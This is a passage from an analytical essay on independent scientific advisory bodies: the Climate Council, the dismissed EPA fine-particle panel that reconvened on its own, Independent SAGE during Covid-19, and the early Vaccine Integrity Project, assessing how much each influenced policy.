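One argument against the Climate Council campaigning for a single answer is that its founders promised the public a source of information when they asked for money. Brendan Gleeson of the Melbourne Sustainable Society Institute told Crikey that such a source was needed. A group that campaigns for one answer is less useful to people who want to compare several. Climate science can show how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but the choice between nuclear power and more wind farms also depends on cost, attitudes to risk and what people will accept near their homes.

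The council still presents itself as the country's trusted source on climate science, and it uses the same name on its election advertisements. It says its reports go through peer review, which can catch errors, but reviewers see only the questions the council has chosen to study. Readers cannot tell whether it would publish a finding that hurt one of its campaigns. It even chooses its vocabulary to persuade, and adopted the term "climate pollution" after audience research. Separate names for its research and its campaigns would help readers tell them apart.

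In September 2013, Peter Christoff, a climate policy specialist at the University of Melbourne, told Crikey that the new Climate Council would be freer to speak on critical issues but less financially secure, and would lack the authority of a link to government. He said it would be "more easily marginalised as a partisan voice".

Later events partly bear him out. Morrison's conservative government ignored the fire chiefs in the council's network, while Labor's Chris Bowen met them as his first act as climate minister in 2022, according to the council. But Bowen wanted deeper emissions cuts, so he had good reason to welcome them anyway. Campaigning also cannot be the only cause of the partisan label, because on the day of the launch, when the council still had its rule against policy comment, Hunt was already describing its donors as people investing in "those with a particular view". Columnists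 in Rupert Murdoch's newspapers had called the Commission alarmist while it was still an official body. One organisation's history cannot show whether advocacy itself reduces trust in scientists, but researchers have tested this by experiment.

### Two claims of influence

The Climate Council claims a part in several national decisions, including a 2024 vehicle efficiency law that limits the average emissions of the new cars and vans each supplier sells. The council says it helped secure a government commitment in 2023 to design such a standard, and that its campaign then "made a significant contribution" to the law.

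The council campaigned for a vehicle efficiency standard, and Parliament passed one, but the council cites no document in which ministers adopted its advice. The carmakers' influence is clearer. In March 2024, after they objected to the draft rules, the government moved some large four-wheel drives into a category with looser limits. The council may have helped to stop ministers from making further concessions, but that would be very hard to prove.

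In September 2025 the Australian government set a target of cutting national emissions to 62–70% below their 2005 level by 2035. The Climate Council says its advocacy was "instrumental" in lifting the upper figure to 70%, and that the government would probably not have gone so high otherwise.

There are several reasons for doubt. The Climate Change Authority, an official body, gave the formal advice, and the government adopted the range it recommended. In 2024 the authority had suggested a range of 65–75%, so the upper figure fell during the process. The council may mean that ministers were privately considering something lower still, but it offers no evidence of this. Its own preferred path, published in 2022, would have taken Australia to net zero by 2035. The upper figure matters less than the lower one, since a 62% cut would meet the target.

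The council also says that a parliamentary committee's report on nuclear power used its analysis, and it gives the figure and page, which makes this smaller claim easier to check. The council had made a submission to the committee's inquiry, and its chief executive, Amanda McKenzie, had given evidence. Use of the analysis would be evidence of influence, although a committee's report is not a government decision.

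Flannery regards the change in public opinion as the council's biggest achievement. The council reached a large audience, with 26,350 media items in 2024–25 by its own count. But Australia also had severe fires and floods in that decade, and solar power became cheap. Nobody has separated the council's effect on public opinion from the effects of these other changes.

### The Climate Change Authority

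Labor's climate programme also included the Climate Change Authority, which advises the government on emissions targets. On the day he phoned Flannery, Hunt also signed a brief to close the authority. He could end the Commission with a phone call because no Act of Parliament protected it, but the authority had its own Act. Yeo explained that Hunt therefore had to consult the authority and then get a repeal through Parliament, where Labor and the Greens held the balance of power in the Senate until July 2014.

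The government introduced a bill to abolish the Climate Change Authority, but the Senate never passed it. The Authority therefore continued to report to Hunt, and sent him the annual report its Act required (Climate Change Authority, 2014). The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public lender to renewable energy projects, survived in the same way. Its chief executive, Oliver Yates, who told Wilkinson "My power comes from Parliament," had resisted the coalition's demands to stop lending before the election.

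The authority therefore kept its role in government decisions through a hostile government and could use it when a friendlier one arrived. It can also criticise that government. The Climate Change Authority's *2025 Annual Progress Report released* warned that annual emission cuts would have to double to meet the 2030 target and triple by the early 2030s to meet the 2035 target. The council can make the same point more forcefully and demand a stop to new coal and gas projects, but ministers do not need its advice before they set a target.

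The authority has faced political fights despite its legal standing. In September 2026, News Corp, Murdoch's newspaper group, responded angrily to the authority's report on climate misinformation, according to *Climate Authority's "misinformation" report hit a nerve at News Corp* (Hannam, 2026). Critics can evidently treat an official adviser as partisan too, so Christoff may have overestimated how much a link to government protects an adviser.

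The council is still active 13 years after its launch. In a February 2026 brochure, the Climate Council (2026) listed its priorities as faster growth in renewable energy, tougher rules for large industrial polluters, a strategy to prevent new fossil fuel projects and "shaping the COP31 narrative" (COP31 being that year's UN climate talks). It also publishes research. The Climate Council's *Rising Seas, Rising Bills* puts the cost of sea level rise to Australia at A$855 billion or more this century. In November, the Climate Council's *Pollution Pipeline* (2026) warned that the country's dirtiest proposed data centres could together pollute almost as much as its three dirtiest coal-fired power stations.

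## The dismissed air pollution panel that met anyway, 2018 to 2026

Like Australia's Climate Change Authority, the US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) exists by law, so a hostile administration cannot simply close it. In October 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead disbanded a panel of specialists who helped CASAC review the evidence on fine particles. A year later 20 of them met without the agency and recommended a much tighter limit. The annual limit now in force is within the range they proposed.

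### How the US sets a limit for fine particles

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. They come from wildfires, the burning of fossil fuels and other sources, and contribute to heart disease, lung disease and early death. The EPA sets one limit for the annual average and another for the 24-hour average, both in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³).

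The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the procedure in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), its ruling on the current limit.

1. EPA staff summarise the research in an Integrated Science Assessment. They then write a policy assessment, which discusses the options for keeping or changing the limit.
2. CASAC, whose seven members the EPA's administrator appoints, reviews the evidence and recommends any changes.
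3. The administrator proposes a limit, takes public comments and makes the final decision.

The Clean Air Act requires a thorough review of the limit every five years. The limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when setting it. States can consider cost later, when they work out how to meet the limit. The administrator can reject CASAC's advice but must explain any important difference from it.

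The specialist panels never had that legal standing. The Environmental Protection Network (2018), a group of former EPA staff, explained that CASAC's seven members cannot cover all the research on a pollutant such as particles or ozone. The EPA had therefore appointed panels of extra experts to help CASAC for four decades, but an administrator could drop this custom.

### What the EPA disbanded, and why

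On 10 October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, the acting EPA administrator, named five new members of CASAC and put the seven-member committee in charge of reviewing the limits for particles and ozone. The next day an EPA official emailed the particle panel's members, about two dozen people, to say that their service had ended (Reilly 2018, *EPA scraps science panel*). Wheeler also cancelled plans for an ozone panel. Some accounts date the dismissal to 10 October and others to 11 October.

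Some later accounts also confuse the panel with CASAC. A news item from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, for example, mentions both and then says that the administration disbanded "the committee". CASAC continued, so the EPA still had the official advice that the law required, although CNN (2018) reported that the agency had replaced all the committee's members within the year.

The EPA's spokesman, John Konkus, told CNN that Wheeler had given the job to the seven-member committee "consistent with the Clean Air Act and CASAC's charter". Konkus gave a legal basis for dropping the panel, but no reason the review would be better without it. Wheeler more plausibly wanted to speed up the review. His predecessor, Scott Pruitt, had ordered the EPA to finish the particle review by late 2020, about two years ahead of the original schedule. EPA leaders pointed to the Act's five-year deadline,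 which the agency had rarely met.

Critics suspected that the EPA wanted a result that suited industry. Wheeler had lobbied for a coal company, and CASAC's chair, Tony Cox, was a consultant who had done work for the oil industry. Earlier that year, Cox had told Reilly's news service that he had not decided whether the particle limits needed to change.

In December 2018, two of the members Wheeler had just appointed to CASAC, Mark Frampton and Tim Lewis, called for the panel's return, as Reilly reported. The whole committee made the same request in April 2019. *Uncharted Territory* (Goldman, 2019) quotes the committee's letter, in which members wrote that the evidence exceeded their expertise and that "of any seven individuals".

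Wheeler appointed 12 consultants in September instead of bringing the panel back. The EPA's *Administrator Wheeler Announces New CASAC Member, Pool of NAAQS Subject Matter Experts* (2019) presented them as the agency's response to the committee's request. Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer at North Carolina State University and a former chair of CASAC, had been on the dismissed panel. He wrote in *Disbanded EPA clean air science panel* (2019) that the consultants could answer technical questions but could not take part in the committee's deliberations. He also pointed out that CASAC had no epidemiologist, although epidemiology is central to judging the effects of fine particles.

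### How the former members copied the official procedure

The former members of the CASAC PM Review Panel began with written comments on the EPA's draft science assessment. On 10 December 2018, a group of them sent CASAC and the EPA's public docket a 34-page letter, *CASAC Review of EPA's Integrated Science Assessment (ISA) for Particulate Matter*, with 100 pages of attachments. Seventeen former members sent a second set of comments in March 2019.

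They then arranged a full meeting to review the draft policy assessment. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) hosted it at a hotel outside Washington on 10 and 11 October 2019, a year after Wheeler's announcement. Four of the organisers recall in Scientific American's *We Put Science Back into EPA Air Pollution Standards, But* that they planned it in under six weeks, which would normally have taken EPA staff months.

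The Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel, as the group called itself, followed the EPA's procedure closely:

- The organisers wrote charge questions on the draft policy assessment, along with rules on eligibility and on how the meeting would run.
- Members answered in writing before they met. The Union of Concerned Scientists published these comments with the members' biographies.
- Former EPA staff helped to run the meeting. One of them, John Bachmann, had spent 33 years in the agency's air programmes.
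- Members of the public could attend, watch a livestream or send in comments.
- The panel followed the EPA's ethics rules as far as it could.

Frey chaired the meeting, and the members worked unpaid. Most came from universities, but the panel also included people from state and regional air-quality bodies and a retired scientist from the electricity industry's research institute.

Only 20 of about two dozen former members took part, but there is little sign that dissenters made agreement easier by staying away. At least three of the absentees, Ana Diez Roux, Donna Kenski and Sverre Vedal, had signed the letter of December 2018.

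In a normal review, the panel's members would have questioned EPA scientists, who would then have revised the science assessment before anyone discussed policy. Without this exchange, the panel had to work from drafts, as Goldman (2019) noted in *The Experts Have Spoken*. Gretchen Goldman, a research director at UCS, helped to organise the meeting, so she was not a neutral observer.

On 22 October the panel issued a consensus letter as part of a 183-page report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (2019) said Wheeler would receive the letter and that the panel would present it to CASAC the same day.

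### The panel's advice and CASAC's split

The panel recommended lower limits for both the annual average and the 24-hour average. The last column shows what the EPA eventually did.

| PM2.5 limit (µg/m³) | In force in 2019 | Panel's advice | In force since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual average | 12 | 8–10 | 9 |
| 24-hour average | 35 | 25–30 | 35 |

The panel based its advice mainly on large new epidemiological studies, including one from 2017 that was the largest ever done in the United States. These studies linked fine particles to early death and heart attacks in places that already met the limits. Studies of different populations, using different designs and statistical methods, had similar results, and experiments on people and animals supported them. This consistency matters because a single study might mistake the effect of poverty or smoking for that of pollution, but the same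 error is less likely to affect many different kinds of study.

EPA staff had already reached a preliminary view that the existing limits might not protect health. The panel agreed but proposed tighter ranges than the staff had. The staff had also described how doubts about the newer studies could justify keeping the limits, an argument the panel called "specious".

CASAC met on 24 and 25 October. According to Frey, two of the six members present wanted tighter limits and four thought the existing ones were good enough. The four saw too much uncertainty in the link between fine particles and death or serious illness. Cox had also criticised the EPA's method of judging whether pollution causes harm, in which staff weigh many kinds of evidence together. In April the committee had failed to agree on whether fine particles cause early death.

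The panel had broader expertise than CASAC, which had asked for the panel's return. But CASAC was split, so Wheeler could side with either group, and the law did not require him to answer the panel.

### From rejection to a tighter limit

In April 2020 the EPA proposed to keep both limits. That June, 19 of the panel's 20 members responded in the New England Journal of Medicine with *The Need for a Tighter Particulate-Matter Air-Quality Standard* (Frey, Adams and colleagues, 2020). According to JD Supra, a legal news site, they cited an estimate that long-term exposure would cause between 13,500 and 52,100 deaths a year if the air just met the existing limits. They repeated their advice on the annual limit and added that some risk would remain even at 8 µg/m³.

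The article also raised the question of whether courts, which had often deferred to CASAC, would still do so after the committee lost its specialists, or would turn to the dismissed panel's advice. *Indy Science Panel Touts Tougher Soot Standards, Hopes Courts Will Help* (Reilly, 2019) had reported that panel members were hopeful at their 2019 meeting that federal judges would listen to them.

No court has ruled on the question. Wheeler kept the limits in December 2020, and several groups sued. Joe Biden became president the following month and ordered a review of the decision, so the EPA asked the court to pause the case. The case was still on hold in June 2026.

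In March 2021 Michael Regan, the EPA's new administrator, dismissed the members of CASAC and promised to bring back specialist panels. The EPA (2021) listed the loss of those panels among its reasons for the dismissals. Frey joined the EPA that year and later led its Office of Research and Development, which writes the science assessments. Two other members of the independent panel, Lianne Sheppard and Judith Chow, joined the new CASAC, and Sheppard became its chair.

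In June 2021 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the limit, and it updated the science assessment with newer studies. This time CASAC agreed unanimously that 12 µg/m³ was too high. A majority recommended 8–10, the same range the independent panel had recommended, and a minority recommended 10–11. In March 2024 the EPA set the annual limit at 9 but left the 24-hour limit at 35.

### Why Wheeler chose 12 and Regan chose 9

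The two administrators drew different conclusions partly because they used the studies differently. Each epidemiological study has a mean pollution level for the people or places it covers. Confidence in the link between pollution and illness is greatest around that level, because much of the data comes from there.

Wheeler averaged the mean levels in US studies that used air monitors. The result, 13.5 µg/m³, was above the existing limit of 12, so he saw no need to lower the limit. Regan instead used the lowest mean in the key US studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below it.

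Regan's method better fits a law that requires a margin of safety. If one study finds harm at around 10 µg/m³ and another at around 17, the average is 13.5, but the second study is no reason to doubt the harm found at 10. His method depends heavily on the study with the lowest mean, however, and it does not identify a safe level, because none is known for fine particles. The D.C. Circuit, which had accepted the method in earlier cases, ruled that 9 µg/m³ was a reasonable choice but did not find it the only permissible one.

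Regan also had evidence published too late for Wheeler's review, including the study with a mean of 9.3. He gave weight to studies that estimated pollution with computer models as well as monitors, a method he considered an advance.

### The attempt to undo the 2024 limit

In January 2025, the second Trump administration dismissed CASAC's members, including Barbara Turpin of the University of North Carolina, who had also been on the panel that Wheeler disbanded. "I'm not surprised, because this happened last time Trump was president," she said in NPR's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees* (2025). The EPA said it was reversing the previous administration's politicisation of the committees. UCS drew on its 2019 experience for its guide that May and later convened another group on clean air.

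Industry groups and Republican-led states had already challenged the 2024 limit in court, and the EPA had defended it. Under its new leaders, the agency first said it would write a replacement rule, which would have required it to publish a proposal, take public comments and defend the scientific case for a change. In November 2025 it stopped defending the limit and asked the court to strike it down, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Respondents' Motion for Vacatur* (2025). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* describes this as a way to avoid the full rulemaking process.

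The EPA now argued that in 2024 it should have considered costs and should have carried out a "thorough review" first. It had updated only part of the science assessment, which it conceded was not a thorough review. On 26 June 2026 three judges unanimously rejected both arguments. They held that the law requires a thorough review every five years but also allows the EPA to revise a limit sooner without one, so that it can respond quickly to new science. They followed the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling on costs.

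In August, industry groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026). The states' petition, published by the Kentucky Attorney General, challenges the EPA's power to revise a limit early and the ban on considering cost when it does so.

According to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026), the limit was still in force in mid-November, and there was no sign that the Supreme Court had decided whether to hear the case. A federal court in California has ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas fail to meet the limit. States with such areas generally have to plan how to clean up their air. The EPA has begun identifying those areas, though it says it does not think the limit should take effect.

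### How much credit the panel deserves

The change of government was decisive. The panel gave the same advice on the annual limit in 2019 and 2020, and Wheeler rejected it. The EPA reconsidered the limit only after Biden's order. Its staff had doubted the old limit before the panel met, so a willing administrator would have had good grounds to act without the panel.

New evidence also played a part. Only two people served on CASAC in both reviews. One of them had supported 12 µg/m³ in 2019 but later concluded, based on the latest evidence, that this level did not protect public health. The replacement of other members does not easily explain that change.

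The match between the panel's range and that of CASAC's majority is weaker evidence of the panel's influence than it seems. Members of the panel had joined CASAC and were likely to read the evidence as they had before, and other experts might also have arrived at 8–10 from the same studies. Regan said he changed course because of the new studies, CASAC's unanimous advice and his own reading of the older evidence. The judges cited these reasons when they upheld the limit and did not mention the independent panel in their opinion.

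The Biden administration would probably have restored a specialist panel, recruited many of the same people and lowered the limit even if the dismissed experts had not met in 2019. The dismissed experts may have sped this up by staying together as a group and publishing a detailed review they could return to. They also drew attention to the loss of the specialist panels, which the EPA gave as a reason for replacing CASAC in 2021. But CASAC's own members and hundreds of other scientists had also complained about the loss.

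The 24-hour limit is a reason for caution about claims that the panel influenced the EPA. The panel wanted to cut the limit from 35 µg/m³ to 25–30, but the EPA left it unchanged in 2024, even though Frey held a senior post and the administrator was sympathetic.

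## Independent SAGE in the Covid-19 pandemic, 2020 onwards

David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007, convened Independent SAGE in spring 2020. Unlike the EPA's particle panel, the group did not begin with a dismissal. Ministers kept saying they were "following the science" on Covid-19 but had published little of the advice they were following.

### What King objected to

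The official SAGE first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. It usually worked in secret because some of the crises it deals with involve national security, as McVitty noted on the higher education site Wonkhe. Officials also feared for the scientists' safety, and many participants did suffer abuse after their names came out.

The secrecy around SAGE mattered more because ministers used its advice to justify their decisions. Some version of "following the science" featured in 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on government decision-making (Hallett, 2025). Outsiders could not check how far the decisions matched the advice.

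On 24 April The Guardian revealed that two Downing Street advisers, Dominic Cummings and Ben Warner, had attended SAGE meetings. Downing Street said they had not taken part in the discussion, according to CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. *Bespoke science*, a study of pandemic advisory committees, reports that Downing Street staff attended regularly from 20 February. It cites the historian Lawrence Freedman, who wrote that their presence raised the question of whether the government was steering SAGE towards advice that suited it.

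Hallett was less critical of such observers, because officials who hear a debate can explain it to absent ministers. But scientists can also hold back without any official asking them to. Hallett reported that John Edmunds, one of the government's disease modellers, said his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March, partly because he did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable.

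King also disagreed with the policy itself. He told The Times that he first thought of a separate group in February, when he saw Britain moving away from the World Health Organization's advice to test widely. So from the start, the group aimed both to make scientific advice more open and to change government policy.

### Members who sat on both bodies

Independent SAGE held its first meeting on 4 May 2020, live on YouTube. Its first dozen members included Anthony Costello, a former director at the World Health Organization; the mathematician Christina Pagel; the virologist Deenan Pillay; and Alison Pittard, who headed the professional body for intensive care doctors.

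Some members of Independent SAGE also advised the government. Susan Michie, a health psychologist, took part in SAGE and its behavioural subgroup, SPI-B. Stephen Reicher, another SPI-B participant, joined Independent SAGE in June. Kamlesh Khunti, a founding member, became a participant in SAGE on 24 September 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Day 7 Transcript* (2023), and stayed in Independent SAGE until May 2021. Independent SAGE also set up a behavioural panel. By October 2021, six of the panel's seven members were also on SPI-B, Clarke reported in *Covid-19's rebel scientists*, an investigation for the BMJ.

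The overlap between the two bodies makes "rival" a slightly misleading word for Independent SAGE. Pagel told Clarke in 2020 that they very rarely gave different advice, and members later wrote that they knew of no fundamental disagreement with SAGE. The main difference was that SAGE gave scientific advice and left policy to ministers, while Independent SAGE could choose its own questions and tell the government what to do. Scientists who belonged to both could therefore use Independent SAGE to recommend policies.

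As with the drug rankings, the overlap also makes agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence that either was right.

### Briefings, questions and reports

Members met online for 90 minutes every Thursday evening. At first they mainly wrote reports. When ministers ended their daily televised briefings in late June 2020, the group began its own weekly briefing on Fridays.

Pagel or another mathematician, Kit Yates, usually presented the latest figures. A guest often spoke on a topic such as long Covid or vaccine safety, and journalists and members of the public then asked questions. The Citizens, a campaign group, ran the broadcasts. By the group's own figures, each briefing drew about 1,200 to 1,500 live viewers on YouTube and 300 on Twitter, and another 10,000 to 20,000 people watched later. CRASSH pointed out that viewers could question the scientists but could not watch them write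 their reports.

Independent SAGE's reports summarised existing evidence and made recommendations. Members often wrote them with those affected, such as teachers, city mayors and trade unions. For the report on schools, they published a draft for consultation, held a public discussion with the BMJ and the parents' website Mumsnet, and answered some of the questions in the final version.

By December 2023 the unpaid members had produced 62 reports, 50 short statements and 139 briefings, according to Independent SAGE's *About*. The official SAGE met 105 times on Covid-19, with contributions from more than 350 scientists.

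### Its advice beside SAGE's and the government's

The government planned to start reopening England's schools more widely on 1 June 2020. On 22 May Independent SAGE advised against that date. It estimated that waiting two weeks might halve the risk of infection for children, and would give the government time to get contact tracing working. SAGE had not recommended a later date, since it left such decisions to ministers. The government kept to 1 June. Independent SAGE's members say that many schools used their report to justify opening later, but don't say how many.

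In June 2020 Independent SAGE proposed a test and trace system led by local public health teams, GPs and hospital laboratories, with money and practical help for people who had to isolate. The government chose a national programme that relied heavily on contractors, and allocated £37 billion to it.

The group complained that SAGE had barely considered suppressing the virus. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (*16 October 2023*, 2023), Costello criticised SAGE for starting from pandemic flu guidance at its meeting of 28 January 2020 and asking modellers how to slow the spread. He said that nobody asked them to model testing, tracing and isolation, and that SAGE had no independent public health expert to object. The Inquiry's counsel asked where in the minutes SAGE had said that Britain could not suppress the virus. Costello replied that the reference to flu guidance implied it. The chair,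 Heather Hallett, added that, according to the minutes, SAGE had asked only how to slow the spread.

Costello's reading is plausible, but he inferred it from brief minutes. Nobody can know how well the local system would have worked nationally. Its offer of financial support did address a known weakness, because many people on low incomes could not afford to stay at home.

In September 2020 SAGE advised a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring cases down. Independent SAGE wanted extra restrictions in October but called for a circuit breaker only after SAGE had done so. Ministers rejected both groups' calls and did not impose a lockdown until November.

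In July 2021, before England lifted its last restrictions on the 19th, members of Independent SAGE and other scientists called the plan "a dangerous and unethical experiment" in a letter to The Lancet. They cited the health secretary's warning that cases could reach 100,000 a day. The government went ahead. In October, Clarke reported that cases had peaked at around 45,000.

Independent SAGE stood by the letter. It said people had not made full use of their new freedoms, and that infections and deaths were still much higher than in almost all the European neighbours that had kept more restrictions. It was the minister who had given the figure of 100,000, and only as a possibility. But the outcome was less than half as bad, which weakens the case for calling the plan reckless, and the group's explanation means that it had overestimated how quickly people would return to normal.

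The group sometimes supported the government. In early 2021 it backed the controversial decision to delay second vaccine doses so that more people could get a first dose.

### What it changed

Independent SAGE's strongest claim to influence concerns government openness. The government published the names of SAGE's participants on 4 May 2020, the day Independent SAGE first met, and all of SAGE's minutes on 29 May. From then on it usually released papers and minutes within two weeks. By the end of April 2021 it had published 684 papers and minutes, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*.

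King told an interviewer that he did not think the timing on 4 May was a coincidence. Pillay, who later chaired the group, would not claim credit for the date. Pillay's caution fits the record better, because the government had released its first two sets of SAGE papers on 20 and 30 March, weeks before King's group existed. Hallett found that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, had started the process and that the Cabinet Office had to approve it. Officials also needed the participants' permission to publish their names, which they are unlikely to have obtained overnight.

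The group probably added to existing pressure from journalists and other scientists. Allyson Pollock, a public health professor who left the group on bad terms, still credits it with doing a lot to make SAGE more open. The group's effect was probably greatest on the release of the minutes later in May, although no document shows this.

SAGE became more open but no more independent. The government still chose the committees' members, set their questions and supplied their staff, according to a BMJ paper by Holly Jarman and colleagues, as summarised by Research Professional News.

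There is less evidence that Independent SAGE influenced policy. Members wrote in 2022 that any effect on the Westminster government was "at best indirect". They thought they had more effect on local councils and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Pagel told Clarke that the politicians who took up the group's recommendations tended to be those "without that much power".

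James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy, suggested to Clarke that strong arguments for lockdown from outside government may have shifted the whole debate towards it. This could be true, but SAGE was also recommending restrictions, and cases were rising. When the prime minister, Boris Johnson, wanted outside challenge in September 2020, he met "dissenting scientists", among them Carl Heneghan of the University of Oxford, who was sceptical of lockdowns.

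### Who called it a success

Much of the praise for Independent SAGE comes from the group and its supporters. In 2022 members published a review of their first year, offering the group as a model for public engagement. Greenhalgh, Costello, Cruickshank and 12 others (2025) described four years of the group's broadcasts in *Independent SAGE as an example of effective public dialogue on scientific research*. They credit the group with communicating clearly and regularly and being willing to work across disciplines, and think its principles could help in other emergencies.

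Both papers are useful accounts of how the group worked. In the first, members admitted that like-minded scientists are prone to groupthink and that the group should have explained its aims and evidence better. But viewing figures and grateful comments do not show whether people understood more or made better decisions. Greenhalgh and colleagues call for research on how best to run informal advisory groups.

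Clarke gave more room to critics. Wilsdon, who had studied the group, found its communication modern and effective. Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet, had welcomed it as a new standard for science policy. Others thought it alarmist, confrontational and too close to activists. Andrew Watterson replied in a letter, *Independent SAGE can be judged on its successes* (Watterson, 2021). He wrote that many outsiders like him saw the members as independent analysts rather than "rebels", and found their reports practical and well grounded.

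The BMJ had supported Independent SAGE. It had run two events with the group, and its editor at the time, Fiona Godlee, chaired one session. The Citizens' *Independent SAGE* quotes her calling the group "a vital part" of Britain's response to the pandemic. *COVID-19 advocacy bias in the BMJ* (2024), a preprint, compared how often the journal published people from groups that wanted stronger measures, including Independent SAGE, and from groups that opposed restrictions, such as HART. It concluded that the BMJ had heavily favoured those who wanted stronger measures, mainly through opinion pieces and short analyses. This makes frequent appearances in the BMJ poor evidence of how scientists in general saw Independent SAGE, though it does not show that the favoured views were wrong. Clarke's article is more persuasive because it appeared in a journal that had supported the group.

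### Three charges and the replies

Critics said Independent SAGE went beyond its expertise. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, argued that scientists can estimate the harms and benefits of a policy but can rarely say what people should do, because that means weighing values and consequences outside any one discipline. Pillay said he had held much the same view until the pandemic persuaded him that scientists who can speak to the public should not be shy of giving such advice. Members also argued that anyone who discusses what evidence means for policy will stray outside a narrow specialism. In *Reflections on UK science–policy relationships in the light of Covid-19*, Michie (2024) asks whether scientists have a duty to challenge politicians who contradict the evidence.

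In their 2022 review, the members described themselves as issue advocates in Pielke's sense, which is a fair and honest description. Early on, however, King said that scientists should give scientific rather than political advice, and the group's website carried the slogan "Following the Science". The slogan was a dig at ministers, but like theirs, it wrongly implied that the science led to one policy.

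Pollock's departure raises a more serious doubt. In summer 2020 she declined to endorse the group's reports on face masks and mass testing, because she thought they understated the uncertainties and possible harms. She asked to add a note of dissent, but other members objected. In an email that September, Pillay wrote that minority reports "will significantly reduce our impact", and Gabriel Scally, a public health doctor, agreed that the group needed a unified voice. That month, Independent SAGE did not renew her membership.

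The group declined to discuss her case with Clarke. It said in general terms that members understood the need to address uncertainty, but that others had exploited claims of complexity to block action, and it cited research on the food, drink, gambling and alcohol industries. That risk is real, but a signed note from a professor of public health is not an industry tactic. Costello had promised in May 2020 that the group would bring together different viewpoints.

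SAGE had a similar fault, since its minutes gave a consensus and left out minority views. Hallett thought the consensus approach worked well on balance, because ministers could not have chosen between competing experts. But she wanted future minutes to state levels of confidence and explain uncertainty. Officials at SAGE's meetings could at least hear the disagreement, whereas readers of Independent SAGE's reports on masks and testing could not know that a member had refused to sign them.

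In June 2020 Independent SAGE called for "zero Covid", which meant suppressing the virus and eventually eliminating it from the country. It also built links with campaigns for the same goal. Pollock questioned the policy's scientific basis, and Pillay acknowledged that other academics had called the group "completely unrealistic". The British government never publicly considered the policy.

Members replied that they wanted to suppress the virus with as few restrictions as possible, through tracing, ventilation and support for people in isolation. They pointed to countries such as New Zealand and South Korea, which had lower death rates and, members argued, suffered less damage to their economies and freedoms. Those examples make a strong case for acting early but are weaker evidence for elimination in Britain, where the virus was already widespread when the group adopted that goal.

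Independent SAGE's name confused people. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE, told Clarke that the name had "almost certainly created confusion", and Wilsdon thought it made the group look more authoritative than it was. Broadcasters sometimes introduced its members as government advisers. On 22 May 2020 Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, tweeted that SAGE had concluded 1 June was too soon to open schools, but the advice had come from Independent SAGE. She later deleted the tweet.

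King answered the next day that the group was not a rival and was working to "supplement existing advice". This addressed the charge of hostility but not the charge that its name caused confusion, which is the easiest of the three to prove and would have been the easiest to avoid. Members corrected broadcasters' mistakes and accepted in their 2022 review that the name carried a risk, but they kept it.

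Conservative newspapers also accused Independent SAGE of left-wing bias, partly because Michie belonged to the Communist Party. *Normal Island*, an academic critique, notes that Labour's health spokesman, Jonathan Ashworth, sometimes appeared at briefings, which is unlikely to have helped the group's case that the government was letting politics distort science. King replied that political ideology was irrelevant to the advice.

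### The Covid Inquiry and the end of regular work

The Inquiry upheld the complaint about secrecy. Hallett concluded in November 2025 that the secrecy had harmed public understanding and kept other scientists from examining the basis for decisions. Vallance told her that the government should have published SAGE's papers and minutes from the start. The Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE, said in a closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that there could be "no real argument" with full transparency. Hallett recommended that in future emergencies the government publish its scientific, economic and social advice, along with the minutes of expert groups, as early as possible. The office has already written internal guidance on doing this for SAGE.

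In her chapter on scientific advice, Hallett explains why King convened Independent SAGE and calls it one of the most visible outside commentators. She does not assess whether the group's recommendations were right. She also does not support the harsher criticisms of SAGE, which she says gave high-quality advice and needs no fundamental change. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* lists three reports from 2026, on healthcare, vaccines and procurement.

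Pillay said in 2021 that the group would last as long as the pandemic did. King left that August, having founded a similar group on climate change. Independent SAGE continued its briefings for almost two years after SAGE's last Covid-19 meeting in February 2022, and ended them in December 2023. The group says it has not disbanded and could restart if circumstances change. Its members stay in frequent contact, and it still publishes regular posts on Substack.

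## How the Vaccine Integrity Project reviews evidence, 2025 and 2026

The Vaccine Integrity Project in the United States publishes evidence reviews and leaves recommendations to medical societies, whereas Independent SAGE summarised evidence and told the government what to do, often in the same report. CIDRAP launched the Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota in April 2025, about six weeks before the health secretary dismissed every member of ACIP.

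### From precaution to first review

At the launch, CIDRAP's director, Michael Osterholm, said the federal system for recommending vaccines faced threats and that it was prudent to ask whether independent groups might have to stand in for it. According to the University of Minnesota's *CIDRAP launches Vaccine Integrity Project*, an eight-member steering committee would first consult doctors, state officials, insurers, vaccine manufacturers and others. Possible activities included developing clinical guidelines, which the project has since left to others. The committee also planned to discuss what should trigger such work and what should end it.

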